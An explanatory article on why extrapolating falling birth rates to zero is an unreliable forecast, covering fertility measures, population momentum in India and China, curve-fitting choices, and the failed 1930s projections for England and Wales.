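# Why extrapolating falling birth rates to zero is an unreliable population forecast

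## What birth rates and population forecasts measure

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a given year. It has fallen in most of the world, and in many countries it is now below 2.1, the level at which a generation roughly replaces itself. Future changes in the rate will affect schools, pensions and the size of the workforce, so people try to forecast it. Some do this by extending the recent fall until the rate reaches zero.

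Suppose a country's TFR falls from 2.0 to 1.5 in ten years, a drop of 0.05 children per woman each year. A straight line continued at the same slope reaches 1.0 after another ten years, 0.5 after twenty, and zero after thirty.

The arithmetic is correct, but a TFR of zero would require that no woman of any age give birth in a whole calendar year, including women who have wanted a baby for a decade. Even a TFR of 0.5, if the rates behind it lasted a lifetime, would mean that at least half of all women had no children. Whatever lowered the rate from 2.0 to 1.5 would have to keep having the same effect on a shrinking and increasingly determined group of mothers. American surveys show little sign of that. Live Science's *Dangers of falling birth rates in the US have been 'dramatically overstated'*, written by demographers, reports that nine in ten adults have children or would like to. Attitudes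 may be shifting, though. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study that found women in their late teens and twenties were much less likely to want children than earlier generations were. That is a reason to expect fewer births, but not a fall to zero.

Norway's figures are close to those in the invented example. Statistics Norway's *Decline in fertility* gives a TFR of 1.98 for 2009 and 1.53 for 2019, and a line through those two points falls to 1.26 in 2025 and zero in 2053. Statistics Norway's *Births* gives an actual TFR of 1.48 for 2025, up from the record low of 1.40 in 2023 reported in the Birth Rate Committee's *Declining birth rates in Norway* (2025). Two years of increase prove little, but Norway had also been through a steeper fall before, from 2.50 in 1970 to 1.75 in 1977. A line through those points reaches zero in 1993,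 when the actual TFR was 1.86.

### Crude rates, total fertility and cohorts

"Birth rate" can mean several things. The crude birth rate is the number of births in a year per 1,000 people of all ages and both sexes. *Births*, the official compilation of 2024 birth certificates by Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues, gives a rate of 10.7 for the United States. A country with many pensioners can have a low crude rate even if its young women have large families. The general fertility rate avoids part of this problem by dividing births by the number of women aged 15 to 44, which gave 53.8 per 1,000. This was the "birth rate" in NPR's headline.

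The TFR takes out the effect of age structure altogether. Statisticians work out a birth rate for each age group, multiply it by five because a woman spends five years in each group, and add up the results. The American figures for 2024 look like this:

| Age of mother | Births per 1,000 women in the year | Multiplied by 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 15–19 | 12.6 | 63.0 |
| 20–24 | 55.8 | 279.0 |
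| 25–29 | 89.5 | 447.5 |
| 30–34 | 93.7 | 468.5 |
| 35–39 | 54.3 | 271.5 |
| 40–44 | 12.7 | 63.5 |
| 45–49 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Total | 319.9 | 1,599.5 |

A thousand women who had children at these rates throughout their childbearing years would have 1,599.5 children, so the total fertility rate (TFR) was about 1.6 children per woman. The Wall Street Journal calculated a TFR of 1.57 for 2025, as reported by To Vima.

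The table also helps explain why a total can fall quickly for a reason that cannot last. The rate at ages 15 to 19 fell from 41.5 in 2007 to 12.6, which took 144.5 births per 1,000 women off the total, or about 0.14 children per woman. Even if teenage births stop completely, the total can fall by only another 0.06 at those ages. Meanwhile, the rate at 40 to 44 has generally risen since 1985. A line fitted to the total continues the teenage decline long after the teenage rate would have reached zero.

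The TFR describes a hypothetical woman because it combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year. Live Science gives the example of a woman who was 20 in 2025. For the year she turns 40, the calculation uses the birth rate of women who were 40 in 2025, although births at that age are becoming more common. Cohort fertility is instead the average number of children that real women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years.

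The two measures can differ a good deal. German women born in 1976 had 1.58 children on average, according to Statement's *German Fertility Rate Falls to Lowest Level Since 2006* (2026), while the German TFR for 2025 was 1.32. Part of such a gap may be a tempo effect, a temporary dip in the TFR while women postpone births, and part may be a real fall in the number of children younger women will ever have. The size of each part cannot be determined from the gap alone, and the cohort figure for women now in their twenties will not be complete for at least another twenty years. American women aged 40 to 44 have long had about two children each, but this is only mildly reassuring, because many of them had their first children before the decline that began in 2008 had gone very far.

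Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation just replaces itself, usually put at 2.1 births per woman. In the United States in 2024, 1,045 boys were born for every 1,000 girls, and at that ratio a woman needs 2.045 births on average to have one daughter. The rest of the 2.1 makes up for daughters who die before they can have children. The level is higher where more children die young. Statistics Iceland (2026) also uses 2.1 as the replacement level and reports TFRs for 2025 of 1.56 in Iceland, 1.3 in Finland and 2.1 in the Faroe Islands, where the rate had risen from 1.9.

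The number of births depends on the birth rate at each age and on how many women there are at that age. If the number of women falls by a tenth at every childbearing age and the rates stay the same, births fall by a tenth and the TFR does not change. Something close to this happened in Japan in 2025, when births fell by 2.2 percent, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*, while the TFR fell by 0.01 to 1.14, a drop of less than 1 percent. In Iceland, births have fallen by only 10 percent since 1990 while the TFR has fallen by 32 percent, a difference that Nordic Statistics' *Record low fertility in the Nordics* attributes to a 40 percent increase in the number of women. In the United States, births rose by 1 percent in 2024 while the TFR fell by 1 percent. Extending the trend in births is therefore different from extending the trend in the TFR, and a fall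 in births may partly reflect a small generation of mothers.

### How a population projection works

To get from birth rates to a future population, demographers use the cohort-component method. They start with the number of people of each age and sex, then repeat four steps, usually for one or five years at a time:

1. Move every group up in age, so that after five years the people aged 20 to 24 are 25 to 29.
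2. Subtract the deaths expected in each group.
3. Multiply the number of women in each childbearing group by that group's birth rate, and add the surviving babies as the new youngest group.
4. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants, again by age.

Everyone who will be 30 or older in 2050 has already been born, so fertility assumptions don't affect their number. The assumptions affect how many children are born in the next few years, and then how many children those children have, so the effect of a wrong assumption grows with each generation. This is the main reason long projections are much less reliable than short ones. The demographers quoted in Live Science consider a five-year prediction far more reliable than a fifty-year one, and they say to "forget about it" for anything beyond a hundred years.

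The method produces a projection, which is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen. "If the TFR stays at 1.5, the population will be this large in 2100" is a projection, and it can be correct even if the TFR falls to 1.1. It becomes a forecast when someone adds that the TFR will stay at 1.5.

The assumptions can be quite simple. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an expert review of world population forecasting by the American National Research Council, describes the rule that the United Nations then used for countries at or below replacement. The UN assumed that any current trend in the TFR would continue for five years. The rate would then move by 0.07 children every five years until it reached 1.9, or 1.7 in countries that had started below 1.5, and then stay there. The World Bank assumed that such countries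 would return to replacement along a straight line by 2030.

Users often took these projections as forecasts, but their record as forecasts was poor. The National Research Council found that earlier UN and World Bank projections for countries with a TFR under 2.5 overestimated the rate by an average of 0.39 children per woman after twenty years. The agencies expected declines to stop sooner than they did, which is the opposite of the error made by extending a decline to zero.

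### No births, too few births, and a peak

News about falling birth rates tends to run together three separate claims.

A birth rate of zero means that no woman is having children. If the rate fell to zero and stayed there, the population would die out roughly a century later, once the youngest people alive had grown old and died.

If the birth rate stays below replacement, each generation is smaller than the one before, and without immigration the population shrinks. At a constant total fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, with replacement at 2.1, each generation is about 71 percent as large as its parents' generation. After ten generations, or around three centuries, a generation is about 3.5 percent of the original size, though women still have an average of 1.5 children each.

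When the growth rate falls to zero, the population stops growing and peaks. For the world, where migration cancels out, this happens when births equal deaths. Because many people die every day, there must still be many births at the peak.

A birth rate of zero would require women to stop having children, whereas a population can peak while births continue. The current UN projection is a peak of 10.3 billion people in the 2080s, as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reported in July. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University project a peak of 9 billion in 2056, as the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that world fertility may have already dropped below replacement, the level needed to sustain the population, in 2026. In their model, the population still grows for another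 thirty years because of population momentum, meaning that large generations already alive have yet to finish having children. In their long-run projection, the world population shrinks, every country is below replacement and very rich countries have the highest fertility, but children are still born every year.

Some studies examine how the population shrinks after its peak. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) presents one by Samir KC, a researcher at the institute in Austria, that projects the populations of 200 countries and territories to 2300. If births stopped this century, the world's population would reach zero well before then.

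### Two ways to extend a decline

A forecaster who wants to continue a falling trend has to choose a form for it. In a straight-line decline, the rate loses the same amount every year:

*F*(*t*) = *F*₀ − *bt*

Here *F*₀ is the starting rate, *b* is the yearly decline and *t* is the number of years. The line reaches zero when *t* = *F*₀ / *b*. If the rate starts at 2.0 and falls by 0.05 a year, the line reaches zero in year 40.

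In a constant-percentage decline, the rate loses the same share of what is left:

*F*(*t*) = *F*₀ × (1 − *r*)^*t*

For the rate to fall from 2.0 to 1.5 in ten years, the yearly loss *r* has to be about 2.8 percent. At that pace, the rate falls by a quarter every decade.

| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
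| 40 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.47 |

The straight line falls to minus 0.5 children per woman by year 50, which is impossible. The formula doesn't stop at zero, so a forecaster who reports the year of the last birth has to cut the line off by hand before it goes negative. The constant-percentage curve never reaches zero.

Both formulas fit the ten years of data. Between year 0 and year 10 they never differ by as much as 0.02 children per woman, while Norway's actual rate moved by 0.04 between 2024 and 2025 alone. A decade of observations is hardly enough to distinguish them, but only one leads to extinction, so the predicted date of the last birth comes from the choice of formula. Data from more countries does not help much. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found fertility still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting halt in any of them.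 This is serious evidence that fertility is falling, but it is compatible with both columns of the table.

The constant-percentage curve is also an unreliable forecast, even though it never reaches zero. After a century it gives 0.11 children per woman, which would empty a country nearly as fast as no births at all. Fitted to Norway's figures for 2009 and 2019, it gives 1.31 for 2025, which is slightly better than the straight line's 1.26 but still well below the actual 1.48. Neither formula accounts for why people have children, or what might make them stop at one or have a second. The National Research Council concluded that once fertility is low, its further course is "largely indeterminate", and that it will probably vary a good deal.

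## India and China: how births and deaths set the size of a population

India and China both have a total fertility rate (TFR) below replacement level, but India's population grows by more than ten million people a year while China's shrinks. This is partly because Indian women have more children, and partly because China has many more old people and so more deaths.

A population can change only through births, deaths and migration. Demographers write this as the balancing equation:

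*P*₁ = *P*₀ + *B* − *D* + *M*

*P*₀ and *P*₁ are the population at the start and end of a period, *B* is the number of births, *D* is the number of deaths, and *M* is immigrants minus emigrants. The difference *B* − *D* is natural change.

China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Deaths exceeded births by 3.39 million, and the population fell by the same number, to 1,404.89 million. Migration has a negligible effect on China's total, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (BOFIT, 2026).

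Indian registrars recorded 25.47 million births and 8.94 million deaths in 2024, the latest year with official figures, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *Latest Civil Registration Data of India* (2026), which puts the coverage of both registers above 99 percent. The TFR and the rates per 1,000 people come from a separate official survey, which The Wire's *All the States Except Six in North India Are Below Replacement Fertility* and Sanskriti IAS's *Sample Registration System (SRS) Statistical Report 2024 Released* summarise. The Chinese age shares are from the statistics bureau's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026).

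| | India, 2024 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 25.47 million | 7.92 million |
| Deaths | 8.94 million | 11.31 million |
| Natural change | +16.53 million | −3.39 million |
| Births per 1,000 people | 18.3 | 5.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| TFR | 1.9 | about 1 |
| Share of people under 15 | 24% | 15% |
| Share of people aged 60 and over | 10% | 23% |

Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. The UN projects a natural increase of only 13.1 million for India in 2026, according to *India Population Pyramid (2026)*. The Chinese government does not regularly publish a total fertility rate. The last one it published was 1.3, for 2020, and experts now estimate about 1, according to Wu's Associated Press report *China's population falls again as birth rate drops to lowest since 1949* (2026). Yi Fuxian, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calculates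 a rate of 0.97 to 0.98 from the official number of births. He suspects that the real number of births was even lower, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's population shrinks for fourth consecutive year, intensifying fears about future*.

China's births also show how badly a short trend can mislead. They fell from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, and a straight line through those two years reaches zero in 2030. But 2024 was a year of the dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky for a birth, and 2025 was a year of the snake, which they don't. Official planners had projected too many births. When China ended its one-child policy in 2016, they projected 14.33 million for 2025 (Yi, 2026, *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*), about 80% more than the actual number.

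### Why India is still growing

India's TFR was 2.0 from 2020 to 2022 and has been 1.9 since, ranging from 1.2 in Delhi to 2.9 in Bihar. The UN still expects the population to grow to about 1.7 billion around 2060, then decline to about 1.5 billion by 2100, according to Our World in Data's *India, China, Europe, and the United States are on very different population paths*. The continued growth is due to population momentum, which is easiest to see in an invented country.

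Suppose everyone in this country has all their children at age 30 and dies at 90. Three generations are alive at any time: the young (under 30), the middle generation (30 to 59) and the old (60 to 89). Until now each generation has been one and a half times as large as its parents', with 400 old people, 600 in the middle and 900 young. Then fertility suddenly drops to a TFR of about 1.9, the same as India's, so each new generation is only 0.9 times as large as its parents'.

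Over the next thirty years, three things happen:

1. All 900 young people turn 30 and have children, 810 in total.
2. All 400 old people die.
3. Everyone else moves up a group, so the 900 become the middle generation and the 600 become the old.

Repeating these steps gives the following table. The last four columns show the population at the end of each period.

| Years | Births | Deaths | Natural change | Young | Middle | Old | Total |
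|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 900 | 600 | 400 | 1,900 |
| 1–30 | 810 | 400 | +410 | 810 | 900 | 600 | 2,310 |
| 31–60 | 729 | 600 | +129 | 729 | 810 | 900 | 2,439 |
| 61–90 | 656 | 900 | −244 | 656 | 729 | 810 | 2,195 |

Fertility is below replacement from the start and births fall in every period, but the population still grows for sixty years, by 28 percent in total. Deaths are low at first because the people dying were born long ago, in small generations. Deaths exceed births only when the generation of 900 dies.

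*The time to decline* defines momentum as demographers usually measure it, by how much a population would grow if fertility moved immediately to replacement level. In the invented country, every new generation would then number 900, and the total population would settle at 2,700, 1.42 times its starting size. Real fertility takes decades to fall, and *On the momentum of pseudostable populations*, by Feichtinger, Rau and Novák, extends the analysis to populations whose fertility falls at a constant rate.

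India's real age structure looks much like the first row of the table. Adding up the age groups in *India Population Pyramid (2026)* gives 733 million people under 30, half the population, and only 235 million aged 55 or over. In thirty years the 636 million people who are now 25 to 54 will be 55 to 84, and many more Indians will die each year than do now. The number of potential mothers has almost stopped growing. India has 179 million women aged 20 to 34, and 169 million girls will replace them in twenty years. Births will therefore increase little or not at all, and most of India's remaining growth will come from the delay before deaths catch up with births.

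The delay tends to last about a generation. The Global Burden of Disease study *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* estimates that deaths begin to outnumber births roughly thirty years after the TFR falls below 2.1. China's TFR fell below 2 in the early 1990s and its population began to shrink in 2022, which fits this estimate well. The UN's peak for India would come some forty years after the country dropped below replacement, but that date depends on future fertility as well as momentum. In an earlier set of UN projections that the Pew Research Center describes, India's population peaked at 1.7 billion in 2064, but with a TFR higher by half a child it passed 2 billion by 2068.

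Down To Earth's *World population day* reports that the UN attributes 79 percent of the world population growth it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to the youthful age structure left by past growth. This makes the world's population easier to forecast a few decades ahead. Geruso and Spears note in *With a Whimper* that the UN's 1990 projection of 8.5 billion people in 2025 was only 3.6 percent off. Agencies could badly misjudge the future total fertility rate of low-fertility countries and still get the world's population nearly right.

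### Momentum in reverse

The same mechanism works against a country that has had low fertility for a long time. Suppose each generation has been 0.7 times as large as its parents' generation, which corresponds to a TFR of about 1.5, so there are 1,000 old people, 700 middle-aged and 490 young. Fertility then returns overnight to replacement level and stays there.

| Years | Births | Deaths | Natural change | Total at end |
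|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2,190 |
| 1–30 | 490 | 1,000 | −510 | 1,680 |
| 31–60 | 490 | 700 | −210 | 1,470 |
| 61–90 | 490 | 490 | 0 | 1,470 |

The population shrinks by a third after fertility has fully recovered. Births stay at 490 because only 490 people can become parents. That generation would need a TFR of about 4.3 to have 1,000 children, as many as there are old people now.

Most of the fall in China's births so far came from lower birth rates. Births more than halved over the past decade, while the number of women of childbearing age fell by 13 percent, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now*. The shortage of mothers will matter much more from now on. Yi expects the number of women aged 20 to 34, who have 85 percent of China's children, to drop from 105 million in 2025 to 58 million in 2050. The women who will fill about two thirds of that age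 range in 2050 have already been born, so the drop does not depend much on future fertility.

If birth rates stayed at their 2025 level, births to women in this age group would fall by 45 percent. Even to keep the number of births unchanged, birth rates would have to rise by about 80 percent, taking the TFR from a little under 1 to almost 1.8, which almost all forecasters would call a strong recovery.

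Meanwhile deaths will rise. People born in China's baby boom of the 1950s are now reaching the ages at which many people die, and a larger boom followed, with more than 20 million births a year for over a decade from 1962. Rhodium Group applied 2024 death rates to the people alive today and found that annual deaths would reach around 15 million by 2035. Even if births held steady at the 2025 level, China would lose 7.6 million people in 2035 and nearly 60 million over the decade. The UN projects that China's population will be 633 million in 2100, less than half of today's, according to the Associated Press' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*.

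### The long-run rate of decline

Momentum fades once the age structure has adjusted to the new fertility. After that, if fertility and mortality stay the same and nobody migrates, the population changes at a steady rate that depends on the net reproduction rate (NRR) and the length of a generation, *T*. The NRR is the average number of daughters per woman who live to replace their mothers, and it equals 1 at replacement level. *T* is roughly the average age of mothers when they give birth.

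After *T* years, a new generation is NRR times as large as the one before. A population that changes at a steady rate *r* is e^(*rT*) times as large after *T* years. Setting these equal gives e^(*rT*) = NRR, and therefore

*r* = ln(NRR) / *T*

With an NRR of 0.72 and a generation of 30 years, the population shrinks by about 1.1 percent a year. The natural logarithm of 0.72 is −0.3285, and dividing by 30 gives a yearly rate of −0.01095. At that rate, the population halves in ln(2) / 0.01095, or about 63 years.

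An NRR of 0.72 corresponds to a TFR of about 1.5, so the example is ordinary. *The time to decline* gives UN estimates of the NRR for 2010–2015 as 0.763 in Europe and 0.699 in Eastern Asia. With 30-year generations, those rates would halve the populations every 77 and 58 years, respectively. No country was shrinking nearly that fast, because momentum was still keeping deaths down. The largest natural decrease was in Bulgaria, at 0.57 percent a year.

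The gap between the present rate and the long-run rate is even wider in China. Deaths exceeded births by 0.24 percent of the population in 2025, but if a TFR of 0.97 or 0.98 lasted, the population would eventually shrink by about 2.6 percent a year, halving every 27 years. If India's TFR also stayed constant, its natural increase of about 1.2 percent a year would eventually become a decrease of 0.3 percent a year, and its population would take two centuries to halve.

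Annual births can fall a long way without births per woman approaching zero. Geruso and Spears ran a cohort-component projection that follows the UN's medium path to 2100, after which each country's TFR moves to a common low level over a few decades and stays there. Their main example used 1.66, the American rate in 2020. Nine women with about this average might include one with no children, two with one child, five with two, and one with three. At this rate worldwide, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to under 20 million by 2345.

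The next table shows their results for five levels of fertility. The last column gives the halving time from the formula above, assuming 30-year generations and the replacement rate of 2.05 that Geruso and Spears use.

| Long-run TFR | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year | Years between | Halving time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2495 | 2660 | 165 | 160 |
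| 1.66 | 2345 | 2445 | 100 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 2275 | 2345 | 70 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 2240 | 2280 | 40 | 39 |
| 1.0 | 2235 | 2270 | 35 | 29 |

The one-line formula comes within six years of the full model in every row. But it doesn't work for an NRR of zero, because zero has no logarithm and a population without births doesn't shrink at a steady rate.

Fertility may not stay so low for centuries. Geruso and Spears examined the 27 countries where cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. That is strong evidence against a quick recovery. But only women born before about 1980 have finished having children, so the record covers women born over about three decades, while the projection runs for more than four hundred years. The two economists also don't expect the decline to follow the projection until only one couple is left. They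 worry that a disaster could more easily wipe out a population of a few million or a few hundred million.

A common objection is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else. Geruso and Spears reply that these groups' fertility has been falling too, and that many of their children leave. According to research they cite, differences between groups raise the average by only about 4 percent in populations with a TFR below 3, which would raise 1.66 to 1.73. Another study in their chapter found that a small group with very high fertility would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. A group that maintained its high fertility and whose children stayed would still eventually outnumber everyone else, so the objection casts more doubt on the far end of the table than on the next two centuries.

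### When the growth rate reaches zero

Some falling trends can actually reach zero, and population growth is one of them. In *Watching Population Bomb*, published on Do the Math in 2024, the physicist Tom Murphy fitted two curves to the growth rate of the world's population, using UN data from before the pandemic. A straight line through the last six half-yearly points, from 2017 to mid-2019, reaches zero growth in 2042. A parabola fitted to the points from 2009 to mid-2019 reaches it in 2033. The population would peak at 8.8 billion with the line and 8.5 billion with the parabola, much earlier and lower than in the UN's projection. Murphy called the exercise "dumb extrapolation" and did not claim that the world would follow either curve, but it persuaded him that a peak before 2050 was possible.

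Growth is zero when births equal deaths, and a population can pass through that point in either direction, as China's did. In 2025 the world had 132 million births and 63 million deaths, according to Ritchie and Mathieu's (2023) regularly updated page, *How many people die and how many are born each year?* Deaths will rise as large generations grow old, regardless of how many children people have. If births stayed near their present number, growth would end with about 130 million babies still being born each year.

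Ageing does not push births per woman towards zero. Unlike a TFR, a growth rate can also fall below zero, in which case the population shrinks. Murphy himself wrote that "birth rates will never drop to zero", and he expects fertility to rise again at some point.

Even if an endpoint is possible, its date can be very uncertain. Murphy fitted his line to two and a half years of data and extended it more than twenty-two years beyond them. He fitted his parabola to a longer period in which growth first held steady and then fell, so the curve bends downwards and keeps getting steeper.

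An example with round numbers shows how much the bend matters. Suppose growth was level at 1.25 percent a year in 2009, roughly where Murphy puts it during the pause, and then followed a parabola down to zero in 2033. In mid-2019, growth on that parabola is 1.01 percent and falling by 0.046 percentage points a year. A straight line that continues at that pace reaches zero in late 2041. The line and the parabola have the same growth rate and the same rate of decline in mid-2019, but they reach zero about nine years apart. By 2033 the parabola is falling more than twice as fast as in 2019, and the earlier data cannot confirm that the decline will accelerate in this way.

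So far growth has slowed less than either curve implies. With the same round numbers, the line gives a growth rate of 0.74 percent for mid-2025 and the parabola gives 0.66 percent, while Ritchie and Mathieu's figures for births and deaths give 0.84 percent.

The data behind the fits may be part of the problem. Jane O'Sullivan, a researcher who has written about the UN's projections, commented under Murphy's post that recent UN figures for high-fertility countries come more from modelling than from measurement. She thinks the UN has repeatedly assumed that fertility in those countries was falling faster than it was. If so, at least part of the steep recent decline in world population growth is an artefact of the model. Murphy replied that if she was right, it "changes my whole story".

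## England and Wales, 1934: a forecast of 4.4 million people by 2035

In the early 1930s, British women were having too few children to replace themselves, and the crude birth rate had been falling for about sixty years. Enid Charles, a statistician at the London School of Economics, calculated what would happen if the fall continued. In her projection, the population of England and Wales dropped from 40.6 million in 1935 to 17.4 million in 2000 and 4.4 million in 2035.

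Macfarlane, in *Enid Charles*, dates the projection to 1934, the year of Charles's book *The Twilight of Parenthood*, and quotes a summary by the demographer Eugene Grebenik. Charles assumed that birth and death rates at each age would keep falling as fast as Swedish birth rates had fallen between 1921 and 1931. She may have turned to Sweden because the English data were poor. English registrars did not yet ask a mother's age when she registered a birth, and The Spectator's *Population and Privacy* (1937) complained that nobody could calculate the country's fertility rates with any certainty.

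Between 2000 and 2035, the projected population shrinks by an average of 3.9 percent a year. With 30-year generations and a stable age structure, that decline would require a total fertility rate of about 0.65 children per woman. Fertility was still falling in the projection, so the rate would have to be even lower by 2035. The actual British rate in 1935 was 1.79, according to Works in Progress' *Understanding the Baby Boom* (2023).

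Charles also ran the calculation with other assumptions. One scenario left about 19 million people in 2035. In another, the population rose to 43 million by 1975 and then fell to 33.6 million by 2035.

The 19 million figure is close to the result if fertility stays at its 1930s level. The population expert Alexander Carr-Saunders, quoted in Van Bavel's *Subreplacement Fertility in the West before the Baby Boom* (2008), put British reproduction at the time about 25 percent below replacement. Over a century, that would reduce a population with a stable age structure to 38 percent of its size, or 15.6 million, and population momentum would add a few million. Most of the difference between 19 million and 4.4 million therefore comes from assuming that fertility would keep falling.

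All three scenarios were far too low. England and Wales had about 52 million people in 2000, three times as many as in the lowest scenario, and 59.6 million at the 2021 census.

### How a conditional calculation became a forecast

At first the government would not extrapolate. In May 1935 an MP asked for the birth rate at ten-year intervals, and for the population in thirty years if the trend continued. A junior minister gave the crude rates for England and Wales as 28.0 per 1,000 people in 1904, 23.8 in 1914, 18.8 in 1924 and 14.8 in 1934, but said that nobody could forecast the population by extending the trend, according to Hansard (1935), the official record of Parliament. A straight line through the first and last of those rates reaches zero in 1967, when British women were in fact having more children than in 1934.

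Charles's figures reached the House of Commons in February 1937. The MP Duncan Sandys said that if birth and death rates kept falling, the population would fall to 35 million in thirty years and 4.5 million in a hundred (Hansard, 1937). The Minister of Health, Sir Kingsley Wood, also made the forecast conditional that November, when he introduced a bill to collect better birth statistics. He said the population would fall to 5 million "if we accepted certain assumptions" (Hansard, 1937). He also told MPs that the birth rate had stopped falling after 1933 and had risen slightly.

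Some of the press left out the condition. Time reported that, according to Wood, the population of the United Kingdom would drop from 44 million to 5 million in 100 years, which also misapplied a figure for England and Wales to the whole country. The Spectator mentioned that the estimate assumed the present rate of decline, but wrote of the experts, "No one challenges the accuracy of their forecasts." Dominion's *British Population* (1937) gave the numbers to the nearest thousand, with a peak of 40,655,000 in 1940 and a fall to 4,426,000 in 2035.

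In *Falling Population*, a newspaper article from March 1937, Milson argued that readers should trust such numbers because the official 1921 estimate of the 1931 population was off by only 0.13 percent. But nearly everyone alive in 1931 had already been born by 1921, so that success is very little evidence that a hundred-year projection will be accurate.

Experts had better reasons for expecting low fertility. Van Bavel notes that women born around 1900 did not replace themselves in most of western Europe, so the low interwar birth rates reflected more than a change in the timing of births. The economist John Maynard Keynes said in 1937 that a stationary or declining population was coming "in a very short time", though he considered the rate of decline uncertain.

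The American demographer Frank Notestein later listed three reasons why most of his colleagues had expected birth rates to go on falling:

- Small families had spread from the urban upper classes to everyone else, and the highest birth rates were now falling fastest.
- Contraceptives were becoming easier to get, and more people knew how to use them.
- Middle-class standards of living, which encouraged small families, were spreading too.

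These are good reasons to expect the large families of the 1930s to become rarer, but much weaker grounds for predicting how far the small ones would shrink. Notestein wrote that the lowest rates were falling least rapidly, which could just as well have been a sign that the decline was slowing. Charles's lowest scenario depended on the decline continuing in every group for a century.

### A more cautious forecast also failed

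Grace Leybourne, another British statistician, assumed that the birth rate would fall for ten more years, rather than for a century, and then stay level, that death rates would not change, and that nobody would migrate. The Spectator's *In View of a Dwindling Population* called these assumptions reasonable. On that basis, the population of Great Britain would be 44.8 million in 1941, 42.7 million in 1951 and 32.7 million in 1976.

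Milson, describing the same work, said that Leybourne had assumed constant fertility and had forecast that the population of England would fall to 10 million by 1975. Newspaper readers could therefore have thought her forecast was much more extreme than it was.

*The Home Market*, a market research book published in 1939, used Leybourne's estimates to tell manufacturers how many customers to expect. Hardcastle (1964), in *Can we trust the population experts?*, compared these estimates with the actual population. *The Home Market* forecast that Great Britain would have 39.4 million people in 1961, but it had 51.35 million. When the book came out, the population was already about 46.35 million, 1.5 million more than Leybourne had originally expected for 1941.

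The forecast for 1961 was therefore 12 million too low, and most of the error was in the number of children. The book projected 5.5 million children under 15, but there were 12 million. That difference of 6.5 million makes up 54 percent of the error.

Lower mortality explains very little of the difference in the number of children. According to Sandys, one baby in twenty died before its first birthday in 1935. If all of them had survived, the forecast would have risen from 5.5 million children to only about 5.8 million. The number of mothers cannot explain the difference either, since most of the women who had these children were already alive when Leybourne made her forecast. Some of the children came from immigrant families, but most of the difference must be due to women having more children than she assumed.

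The other 5.5 million people were 15 or older in 1961. Some were born in the late 1930s and during the war, so they too were a result of higher fertility. Others were immigrants, or people who would have died if death rates had stayed at 1930s levels. The age totals do not show how large each group was.

Falling mortality explains even less of Charles's error, because she already assumed it in her lowest scenario. Births and migration therefore account for nearly all of the 35-million-person gap in 2000. The 2001 census counted about 4.6 million residents of England and Wales who were born outside the United Kingdom. Without them, the population would still have been about 47 million, compared with the 17.4 million she projected.

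This subtraction understates the effect of migration. The Migration Observatory, a research group at Oxford, distinguishes migration's direct effect, the people who move, from its indirect effect on later births and deaths. The indirect effect has grown. Mothers born abroad had 34.6 percent of babies in 2025, up from 20.8 percent in 2005, according to the Centre for Social Justice, a British think tank. But the forecast's error was already very large long before 2005, and by 1961 it was mainly about births.

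### Why births rose

The rise in births began in the mid-1930s. Works in Progress points out that Britain, the United States, Sweden and France all had rising birth rates before 1939, and that neutral Ireland and Switzerland had baby booms too. Soldiers coming home in 1945 can't have started it. Part of the rise in the TFR may have been a tempo effect, because couples who marry young tend to have their children sooner, but cohort fertility rose as well.

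More women married, and they married younger. In the United States, the share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married rose from 51 percent in 1940 to 70 percent in 1959, and the share of women aged 25 to 34 who had never married fell from 19 to 8 percent, according to Davis's *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*. In England and Wales, childlessness fell from one in five among women born just after the First World War to one in ten among those born just after the Second, according to the Office for National Statistics.

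Why people changed their behaviour is less certain. Works in Progress gives several explanations. Housing became easier to get, which made it easier for couples to marry and start a family. British home ownership rose from 32 percent in 1938 to just over half in 1967. Household appliances reduced the work of raising children. Childbirth became much safer after doctors began using sulfonamides, early antibacterial drugs, in the 1930s. In the United States, maternal deaths fell by 94 percent between 1936 and 1956.

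The Amish avoid most modern appliances but accept modern medicine, and they had a baby boom of similar size, so appliances cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence for medicine is somewhat stronger. American states where maternal mortality fell the most had the largest increases in births, and one analysis attributes 58 percent of the rise in fertility to safer childbirth. This is still a correlation, and the states may have differed in other ways.

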